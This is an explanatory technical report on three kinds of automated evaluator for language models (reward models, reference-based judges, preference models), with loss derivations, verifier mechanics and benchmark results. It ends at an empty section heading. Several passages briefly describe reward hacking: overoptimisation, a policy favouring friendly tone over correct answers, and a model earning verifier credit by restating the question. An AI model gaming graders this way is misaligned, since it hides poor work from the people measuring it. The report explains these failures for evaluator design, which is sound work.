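# Reward models, reference-based judges and preference models: how three kinds of automated evaluator for language models differ

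## What are the three kinds of evaluator, and what does each one see and return?

An automated evaluator is a program that grades what a language model writes. Developers use three kinds, and people often mix up their names. A reward model takes a question and one answer and returns a score. A reference-based judge takes the question, the answer and a reference answer known to be good, and returns a measure of how well the two answers agree. A preference model takes the question and two competing answers and returns the probability that people would choose the first.

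A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. The text someone gives it is the prompt, and the text it writes back is the response. A model trained only to predict text can continue a document but often fails to answer a question, so developers add post-training, which shapes how the model responds. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, teaches the classic sequence in three steps. First, instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Next, developers train a reward model on human preferences to score the quality of responses. Finally, they use the scores to improve the language model, either by training it on its own best-scoring responses or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Reinforcement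 learning on a score learned from human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, whose responses the evaluator grades, is called the policy.

Developers usually collect human preferences as comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses. They ask for a choice because choosing is easier than scoring. Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), gives the example of a listener who can tell which of two songs they like more without being able to score either.

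A reference answer is an answer that someone accepted as correct or good before grading began, such as the numerical answer to a maths problem or a professional's translation of a paragraph. Many prompts have no reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for evaluators that use reference answers, includes questions whose answer is a number, an algebraic expression, a multiple-choice option or free text, and excludes proofs and open-ended requests.

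Developers can use a grade to measure a model, for instance to find out whether this month's version beats last month's, or to train one, as in RLHF. Singh, Xu and colleagues observe that language models set up as judges now do both jobs. Research on reward modelling and research on evaluation metrics developed largely separately, though. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) surveys both fields, reports that reward models do worse than dedicated metrics on the specialised tasks it tested, and argues for closer collaboration. The distinction between measuring and training matters because training changes the model in whatever direction raises the grade, while measuring leaves it unchanged.

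### Three signatures

Programmers describe a function by its signature, meaning the list of its inputs and the type of its output. The three evaluators have these:

- R(prompt, response) gives a score.
- J(prompt, response, reference) gives a degree of agreement.
- P(prompt, response A, response B) gives the probability that people choose A.

An evaluator "sees" only its inputs. It may also have knowledge from training. A large reward model, for example, may well have learned a good deal of arithmetic, but its inputs don't include the correct answer.

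A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small extra layer computes this number from the model's internal state at the end of the response. The model is trained on pairs of responses but scores one response at a time. The score has no natural unit. Lambert shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, and Yan and colleagues point out that scales vary a lot between reward models. A score of 1.9 therefore means little without another score from the same model, for the same prompt, to compare it with.

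Yan and colleagues write a reward model as R(q, r) and a reference-based judge as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, r is the response and gt is the "ground truth", their name for the reference answer. A reward model has to estimate how good a response is from what it learned in training, whereas a reference-based judge only has to check whether the response agrees with the reference answer, which a few lines of ordinary code can sometimes do. A reference-based judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" is a verifier. Others return a grade, such as a score from 1 to 5.

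With a preference model the reference disappears again and a second response comes in. An output of 0.5 means that people would split evenly, and 0.9 means that nine in ten would take response A. This is pairwise grading. Reward models and reference-based judges do pointwise grading, which takes each response alone. (Huyen's word for the pairwise kind is "comparative".)

| | Reward model | Reference-based judge | Preference model |
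|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt, one response | Prompt, one response, reference answer | Prompt, two responses |
| Output | A score | Agreement with the reference | Probability that people choose the first |
| Scale | Usually any real number, with no fixed zero | Correct or incorrect, or a bounded grade | 0 to 1 |
| Usual training data | Pairs of responses with a human choice | None, if rules or a general model do the work; otherwise responses with correctness labels | Pairs of responses with a choice by people or by a stronger model |
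| What it cannot see | A known answer; any rival response | Whether the reference is right; merits that the reference does not cover | A known answer; whether either response is good enough |

The evaluators in the table differ in how many responses they read and, separately, in whether they also read a reference. The table has no column for an evaluator that reads two responses and a reference and picks the response closer to the reference, although such evaluators are easy to build. The three kinds cover the common cases but not every possible one.

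### One prompt, three verdicts

We can compare the three evaluators on an invented example. The prompt is "How many prime numbers are below 30?" and the reference answer is 10, counting 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. Response A contains only "10". Response B is longer and friendlier. It explains what a prime number is and offers further help, but it gives the count as 9.

The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.9. The preference model gives a 67% chance that people prefer B, so P(prompt, A, B) is 0.33. The reference-based judge passes A and fails B.

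The reward model and the preference model are both doing what they were trained to do here, which is predict human choices. Two thirds of a group of raters could easily prefer the warmer answer without stopping to count primes, and for that group 67% would be an accurate prediction. The problem is using a preference to judge a question that has a correct answer. Huyen's example is whether cell phone radiation is linked to brain tumours. A vote between "yes" and "no" records what the voters believe, and a model trained on those votes learns that belief. She adds that people who ask a model a maths question usually do so because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to choose between two different ones.

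(The invented numbers match on purpose. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability, converts a gap of 0.7 into 67%. A preference model trained separately could give some other figure.)

Small changes to the example show the other blind spots. If someone mistyped the reference as 9, the judge would fail A and pass B, and its output would give no sign of the error. Or suppose a response C also gives 10 but lists the ten primes so that the user can check them. The judge would pass both A and C because they match the reference, although most people would find C more useful. A reward model or a preference model can detect that difference. If A had said 11 and B still said 9, the judge would fail both, but the preference model would still have to divide 100% between the two wrong answers because it has no output for "neither".

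If the prompt instead asks for a short poem for a retiring colleague, the reward model and the preference model work as before. The reference-based judge has nothing to compare the poem with unless somebody first writes a reference poem, and even then, good poems may look nothing like it.

### Where the division comes from

Huyen's textbook *AI Engineering* (2025) lists these three kinds of evaluator in its third chapter, *Evaluation Methodology*, as examples of specialised judges. These are small models that developers train for one kind of judgment, whereas a large general model can grade anything on request. Huyen's examples are Google's Cappy for reward models, BLEURT and Prometheus for reference-based judges, and PandaLM and JudgeLM for preference models.

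These examples fit the signatures a little loosely. BLEURT, as Huyen describes it, takes a response and a reference but no prompt, and returns a similarity score from about −2.5 to 1.0. Prometheus takes the prompt, the response, the reference and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a grade from 1 to 5, assuming that the reference deserves a 5. PandaLM returns the better response with an explanation. Huyen defines a preference model as returning only the better response, while the definition used here requires a probability. The probability also shows which response is preferred, since anything above 0.5 means A, and it distinguishes a near-tie from a clear preference.

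Cappy is the surprising entry. Anyone who meets reward models through RLHF would expect a model trained on human comparisons, and Cappy had none. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Cappy*, started from RoBERTa, an older model for reading text, and put a layer on top that returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 160 million examples, each made of an instruction, a response and a score, and they manufactured the scores from existing datasets in three ways:

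- The dataset's own answer got 1.0.
- A mismatched answer got 0.0. This was a wrong option in a classification task, or the right answer to some other question in a writing task.
- For values in between, two existing language models wrote new responses, and each got a score for its overlap in wording with the dataset's answer, by a standard measure named Rouge-L.

So Cappy learned from reference answers but doesn't need them in use. Tan and colleagues contrast it with RLHF reward models on this point and count needing less human annotation as an advantage. Cappy is still a reward model by its signature, because it takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. But its score estimates whether the response is correct, while an RLHF reward model's score estimates how well people would like it.

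Tan and colleagues also compared the two on 11 language-understanding tasks. The larger Cappy (360 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) picked the right option 56.6% of the time on average, against 53.3% for a somewhat larger reward model trained on human feedback. Every task offers a fixed set of options, which suits a scorer trained on correctness, so the gap is little evidence of which would grade a chat better. It does suggest that two evaluators with the same kinds of input and output can be good at different things, and that training data should have its own row in the table.

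### Names that clash

The term "preference model" causes the most confusion. Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers on training assistants from human feedback use it for a model that takes one response and returns a number, which this report calls a reward model. Lambert's textbook uses both names for one model in the label "Bradley-Terry RM (Preference Model)". This usage makes sense because the model learns to produce the number from preference data, and the numbers for two responses together give a predicted preference. In this report, however, a preference model always takes two responses at once.

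Yan and colleagues use the term "reference-based reward models" because the output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, but by its inputs such an evaluator is a reference-based judge. "Verifier" also has more than one meaning. The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, used it for a trained model that reads a problem and a solution and predicts whether the solution is correct. That model receives no reference answer at grading time, so its inputs and output are those of a reward model. Lambert traces what were later called outcome reward models back to it.

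In Huyen's earlier experiment, *predictive human preference* (2024), a predictor takes a prompt and the names of two language models and estimates which model users will prefer, before either has responded. It never receives a response, so it can't grade one and isn't a preference model, despite the similar name. It correctly predicted 76.2% of the matches that didn't end in a tie, compared with 74.1% for a ranking of the models that ignored the prompt. The predictor may be useful for sending easy prompts to a cheaper model.

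The last name, "LLM judge", describes how an evaluator is built. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) with a prompt that asks it to grade, and the prompt determines which of the three kinds it is. Huyen's chapter gives a sample prompt for each kind. One supplies a question and an answer and asks for a score from 1 to 5, one adds a reference answer and asks whether the two answers are the same, and one supplies two answers and asks which is better. The same model can respond to all three. Lambert classes LLM judges under "generative reward modeling", the name for evaluators that write out an assessment before they give a verdict. But the sample prompt he reproduces there gives the judge two responses and asks for A, B or a tie, so that judge is a preference model that doesn't return a probability.

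Eugene Yan makes nearly the same split from a practitioner's perspective in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*. He distinguishes direct scoring, pairwise comparison and reference-based evaluation, and warns that the three "are not interchangeable". Yan considers pairwise comparison more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness. It is poorly suited to checking whether a response followed its instructions, because a developer needs to know that about each response by itself.

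## How does a reward model turn human comparisons into one score?

An RLHF reward model learns to score individual responses from data that record only which of two responses somebody preferred. Developers assume that each response has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. They then train the model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

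### Comparisons, a new output layer and a loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. But the same response appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step prevented this.

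A reward model replaces the language model's last layer, which scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, with a small layer that computes a single score. This score is a weighted sum of the values in the model's internal state at the final token. The new layer uses the final token because the model has by then processed the whole prompt and response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the new layer's weights at random, so the scores are meaningless before training.

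A reward model scores a response in one pass through the network because it writes no text. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang (2025) considers conventional reward models the only kind fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new responses to score.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits an example. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce it. The usual loss for reward models comes from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

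### Deriving the loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the score and can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength gives

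P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and zero into 0.5. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

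Developers want the parameters under which the choices in the dataset would have been most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

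### The primes example in numbers

In the example of the prime numbers below 30, the reward model gave 1.2 to response A (the bare, correct "10") and 1.9 to response B (friendlier, but with a count of 9). The gap is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is 0.67. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.67, or 0.40. If the annotator chose A, the gap becomes −0.7 and the loss is 1.10.

The correction that training makes is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. That is 0.33 if the annotator chose B and 0.67 if the annotator chose A, so the unexpected choice pushes the scores twice as hard. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same factor but describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores. By the formula it is larger still for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.)

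Now suppose that many annotators see this pair and two thirds of them choose B.

| Gap (B minus A) | Predicted share for B | Loss when someone chooses B | Loss when someone chooses A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.79 |

The average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores predicts the actual split in people's choices. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the majority's choices but increase it on the minority's. If the dataset holds only one person's choice for a pair, widening the gap always lowers that pair's loss, so the model has to learn to limit the gap from similar pairs on which other people chose differently. Lambert reports that developers usually train for just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

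### What the scores leave open

Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. If 5 is added to both scores, so that A has 6.2 and B has 6.9, the gap is still 0.7 and the loss does not change. A developer could also add 5 to the score of every response to this prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another prompt, and the model would fit the data equally well, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts.

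Scores for different prompts are therefore hard to compare. A retirement poem that scores 2.5 isn't necessarily a better response than B, which scored 1.9. The offsets between prompts are probably not random, since one network computes all the scores, but nothing in the loss corrects them when they are off. A score of 1.9 can't be read as a grade either, since the better of two poor responses may also get a high score. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and recommends testing it on comparisons that weren't in its training data.

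Developers often choose a zero point for the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their contractors. This makes the numbers tidier, but it shifts every score by the same constant, so it can't make scores for different prompts comparable.

The gap between two scores is more informative. It is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 0.7 corresponds to odds of about two to one. Doubling both scores in the example would widen the gap to 1.4 and raise the prediction for B from 67% to 80%, so the data constrain the size of gaps. Gaps can be read this way only for models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which tested whether reward models' probabilities are accurate, left out two models trained by another method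 because their outputs can't be interpreted this way.

Scores can also be erratic on text unlike the training data. The 2024 Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* reports a public reward model's scores for a sentence fed to it one word at a time. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.38, and the finished question scored 1.30.

### Putting the score to use

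In reinforcement learning, developers don't maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy wrote, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gives to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

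The best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the primes prompt, this multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.7/β). That factor is about 2 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it is about 1,100, and the policy has in effect learned to favor B's friendly tone over a correct count of the primes. The offset has no effect here, because a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels out in the rescaling.

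Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing, and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. If the penalty is too weak, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the policy's results on some standard language tests, so they added a third term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text well.

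Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses the same loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π/π₀). Raising this value for the chosen response relative to the rejected one changes the policy itself, so developers don't need a separate reward model, only a copy of the starting model to compute the ratio.

Best-of-n uses the score without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order within a prompt matters, so offsets between prompts don't affect the choice here either.

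A developer who filters training data by keeping every response above a fixed score, whatever its prompt, may keep mediocre responses to some prompts and throw out good ones to others. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately avoids this, as does filtering comparisons by the gap between the two responses' scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered tens of millions of comparisons this way in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, keeping a pair without relabelling it when their reward model confidently agreed with the recorded choice.

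### Reward models that learn from other labels

Comparisons suit questions of taste, but a maths solution can be marked right or wrong without comparing it to another. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Developers can produce these labels by checking the answers against reference answers. In the form that Lambert treats as standard, the model predicts at every token the probability that the final answer will be correct, and a developer combines these predictions into one score. A score of 0.9 means a predicted 90% chance of being correct whatever the prompt, so adding a constant to every score would make the scores fit the labels less well.

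An outcome label doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from luck. Suppose a solution lists the primes below 30 as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 27, with 27 in place of 29. It still counts 10 primes, which is correct, so it gets the label 1. A process reward model scores each step, so each step in its training data needs a label, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. An annotator would mark the step with 27 as incorrect. Labelling steps takes far more work than labelling outcomes, and the labels record only whether a step is valid, not whether it leads towards the answer.

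Some researchers use the Bradley-Terry loss to train a model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and call the result an outcome reward model. This name can be misleading, since Lambert counts it as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. As with other Bradley-Terry models, adding the same constant to all its scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts.

Other reward models learn from ratings. Zhilin Wang describes regression reward models, which predict a response's rating on a 5- or 10-point scale. ArmoRM, an open model from 2024, predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and combines them into one score. Its training data contain 569,000 examples and cover 19 attributes, though each example has ratings for only some of them.

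Combining human comparisons into a single score loses information, including how much people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic. The paper's model draws many possible scores for the same response, and their spread indicates how much people's judgments would vary. A developer can average these scores for ordinary training, or prefer responses whose lower scores are still acceptable.

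### From two-second clips to 26 million pairs

Before reward models of this type were applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues used them with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better behaviour, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to score with a handwritten formula. The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The losses that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues later used for language models don't include this assumption.

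Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries written by their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Doubling the reward model's training data raised its accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.

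Ouyang and colleagues extended this to many kinds of instructions, with rankings for 33,000 prompts. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to improve on that measure. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

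By early 2025, progress among open reward models had stalled. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the first public test for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. One of the leaders was INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that INF-ORM's developers took about 80,000 pairs from an earlier dataset by the company Skywork and had GPT-4o label how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one.

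Liu and colleagues at Skywork kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and improved the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources. Human annotators checked a small part under strict rules, using a search engine for factual claims and running code to test it. Language models labelled more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples and concentrating on the kinds of pair the current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The team then screened the remaining comparisons automatically and trained on 26 million.

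The new 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 over seven tests, against 73.8 for INF-ORM. A newer base model probably accounts for some of that lead. Two Skywork models from the Llama 3 family allow a closer comparison. The new one with 3 billion parameters scored 77.1, and the older one with 8 billion scored 69.1, so more and cleaner data evidently outweighed the smaller size. With the same data, larger models still score higher, but the gain shrinks with each step up in size. The Qwen3 versions with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3.

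The evidence for changing the loss is weaker. Llama 2's developers required a larger gap between scores when annotators had a strong preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as they scaled up. Liu and colleagues compared several models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter base, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that using preference strength matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Preference strength may be worth recording mainly when comparisons are scarce.

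General training data also only partly prepare a reward model for specialist fields. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on 1,331 pairs of responses to legal questions in Chinese. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the better response 78.1% of the time, the best result among reward models that return only a number. Qwen3-8B without any reward training, prompted to compare the two responses, reached 75.7%, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.9%. Huang and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of good legal comparisons to train on.

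## How does a reference-based judge compare a response with a known answer?

Grading against a reference answer is hard mainly because the same answer can be written in different words or notation. Developers can count the words the response and reference share, measure their similarity with a trained model, have a large language model grade the response against the reference, or extract the final answer from each and test whether the two are equal.

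### Counting shared words

The best-known overlap measures are BLEU, published in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, published in 2004 for summaries. BLEU computes the share of the response's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the response is shorter than the reference. ROUGE mainly measures the share of the reference that occurs in the response. ROUGE-L, the version used for some of Cappy's training scores, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

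Suppose a patient asks when to take some tablets, and the reference is "You should take the tablets every morning before breakfast".

| Response | Single words shared | Two-word runs shared | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You should take the tablets every morning after breakfast" | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| "Have your pills first thing, before you eat anything" | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.11 |

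The near-copy scores high even though it contains the wrong instruction. The paraphrase is correct but scores zero, because it has no two-word run in common with the reference and BLEU is zero if any share is zero. Developers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these errors, and they can supply several references, but neither remedy gives the word "after" more weight than any other word.

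Overlap works better when the items counted carry the meaning. In *GPBAM*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 language models write legal opinions on 81 practice exam cases in German public law. They rejected word overlap as a way to grade the opinions, because lawyers can put the same analysis in different words. But they measured how closely each opinion's statute citations matched those in the reference solution, and across the 32 models this correlated at 0.94 with the grades from LLM judges. That result compares whole models, so it doesn't show that counting citations could grade a single opinion.

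### Measuring similarity with a trained model

BERTScore, from 2019, measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches, so "pills" can match "tablets". It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore pairs each word in the response with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities, without using any human ratings.

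BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, were trained on human judgments of translations. BLEURT's developers at Google started with BERT and made millions of altered sentences from Wikipedia, for example by dropping words or translating a sentence into another language and back. They trained the model to predict each altered sentence's score against its original on existing measures, including BLEU and BERTScore, and then trained it on the human ratings. COMET starts from a multilingual model and takes the source text as input as well as the reference. In translation, the source text is the prompt, so COMET, unlike BLEURT, has all three inputs of a reference-based judge.

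These measures handle the paraphrase about the tablets better than word overlap does, but the near-copy is still a problem. "Before" and "after" occur in much the same contexts, so BERTScore would probably treat them as similar and give the wrong instruction a high score. A measure trained on human ratings may do better if its training data contain enough errors of that kind. The developer has no way to specify that timing matters most in this prompt.

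### Grading with a reference and a scoring guide

Prometheus, from 2023, lets the developer specify what matters in a rubric, which names a quality to assess and describes the kind of response that gets each grade from 1 to 5. For the tablets, the rubric could assign a 1 to any response with the wrong timing, however close its wording is to the reference. Prometheus was trained on about 100,000 responses that GPT-4 wrote, along with GPT-4's grades and written feedback, and it writes its own feedback before it gives a grade.

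A general LLM can do the same job without special training, even for long documents. The reference solutions in *GPBAM* average 7,080 words. Three LLM judges compare each essay with the reference solution, and the essay's grade is the median of their three scores. Al Zubaer and colleagues checked the scale by submitting texts whose grade was obvious. The reference solutions scored 100, while solutions to a different case and repetitions of the facts scored 0. Middling essays are harder to grade, and people disagree about them too. In a study that Al Zubaer and colleagues cite, many markers regraded the same law exam answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

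A graded scale is awkward when an answer is either right or wrong, because someone has to decide which grades count as right. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions with definite answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, gave the correct verdict 75.1% of the time. GPT-4o, which was asked directly whether each answer was correct, did so 96.4% of the time.

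### How a verifier reaches its verdict

A verifier extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Chen and colleagues write the whole check as

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

where ε extracts the final answer from response r to question q. The function ψ normalises that answer and the reference answer a, and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if they aren't.

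According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used rule-based tool, extracts an answer by searching the response for typical answer formats, starting with the most specific. If a format occurs several times, the tool tries the last occurrence first, since answers tend to come at the end. Simple rules like this can extract the wrong answer. "There are 10 primes below 30" correctly answers the earlier prompt about prime numbers, but a rule that takes the last number extracts 30. Hugging Face therefore recommends telling the model to put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command.

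Math-Verify normalises the answer by removing formatting, repairing badly typed fractions, turning 10% into 0.1 and "x = 1" into 1, and converting the result into an expression for SymPy, an algebra program. It can also drop units, so "10 cm" matches a reference answer of "10", but "10 m" presumably would too.

Math-Verify tests equivalence by starting with the comparisons that take the least computation. It compares the two texts, then their structure, so that a + b matches b + a. Next it compares numerical values to a set precision, so that 0.333333 matches 1/3. It can also subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. It compares sets element by element.

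These details can change a model's score considerably. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require maths answers in one exact sentence, and its checker rejected many correct answers written in another form. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company regraded all 3,751 models, their scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old checker couldn't read.

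Equal value isn't always the right test, though.

| Reference | Response | Comparing characters | Algebra rules | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | Fail | Pass, if set to compare sets | Pass |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| x + 1, for "Simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1)" | (x² − 1)/(x − 1) | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Another rule-based checker, described in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, accepts the example with {1, 2} and {2, 1} when its setting for sets is switched on. Developers need to be able to switch it off because order matters in a pair of coordinates. In the last row, the response has the same value as the reference, but it repeats the question instead of simplifying it. To prevent similar copying, Math-Verify by default rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2). Otherwise, a model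 asked to solve an inequality could earn credit by repeating it.

### Rules and trained verifiers

Rule-based verifiers rarely pass a wrong answer, but they fail many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular verifiers on responses to maths problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but they passed only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset. Some correct answers fail because of trivial differences in how they are written. *TinyV* (2025) lists one case where the reference had a space in "2 x" and the response didn't, and another where the response had ∞ instead of +∞.

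Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics because answers are more often phrases or lists. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A checker built on Math-Verify marked 22.2% of them correct, and a trained verifier marked 78.7% correct. Some of Gemini's judgments may be wrong, but such errors would have to be very common to explain this gap.

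Prompting a language model to check answers isn't necessarily more accurate than using rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based and an LLM verifier on 500 maths problems. The rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the reference was 448/15625, which is the same number. The LLM rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a malformed solution that had miscopied the problem.

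Trained verifiers are language models that learn this one task from examples. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses by 19 language models to questions from 24 test sets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice as correct or incorrect, and people checked the harder maths problems and the cases where the two labels differed. The team also rewrote each maths reference in three to five forms to teach the model to recognise equivalent answers. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was right 96.9% of the time on the team's test set, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Math-Verify was right 65.9% of the time overall and 86.7% of the time on maths questions, the type it was built for.

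Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory also used rewritten formulas to train CompassVerifier. They then studied typical verification errors and made training examples for them. The examples include simplification questions, where an answer equivalent to the reference can still be wrong, and questions with several acceptable answers, where any one of them is enough. A third label, "invalid", covers responses that break off or repeat themselves endlessly.

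On its developers' own test set, the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. The smallest xVerify model, which was very accurate on its own developers' test, scored 79.8%. Liu and colleagues had made the CompassVerifier test harder by removing responses on which simpler verifiers agreed, so a verifier's accuracy means little without a description of the answers it was tested on. CompassVerifier may also have had an advantage because its test and training data came from the same collection, though it kept a smaller lead on VerifyBench, another team's test.

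Developers can combine rule-based and model-based judges. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. The hybrid passed about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it passed were still correct.

### Why reasoning models learn from verifiers

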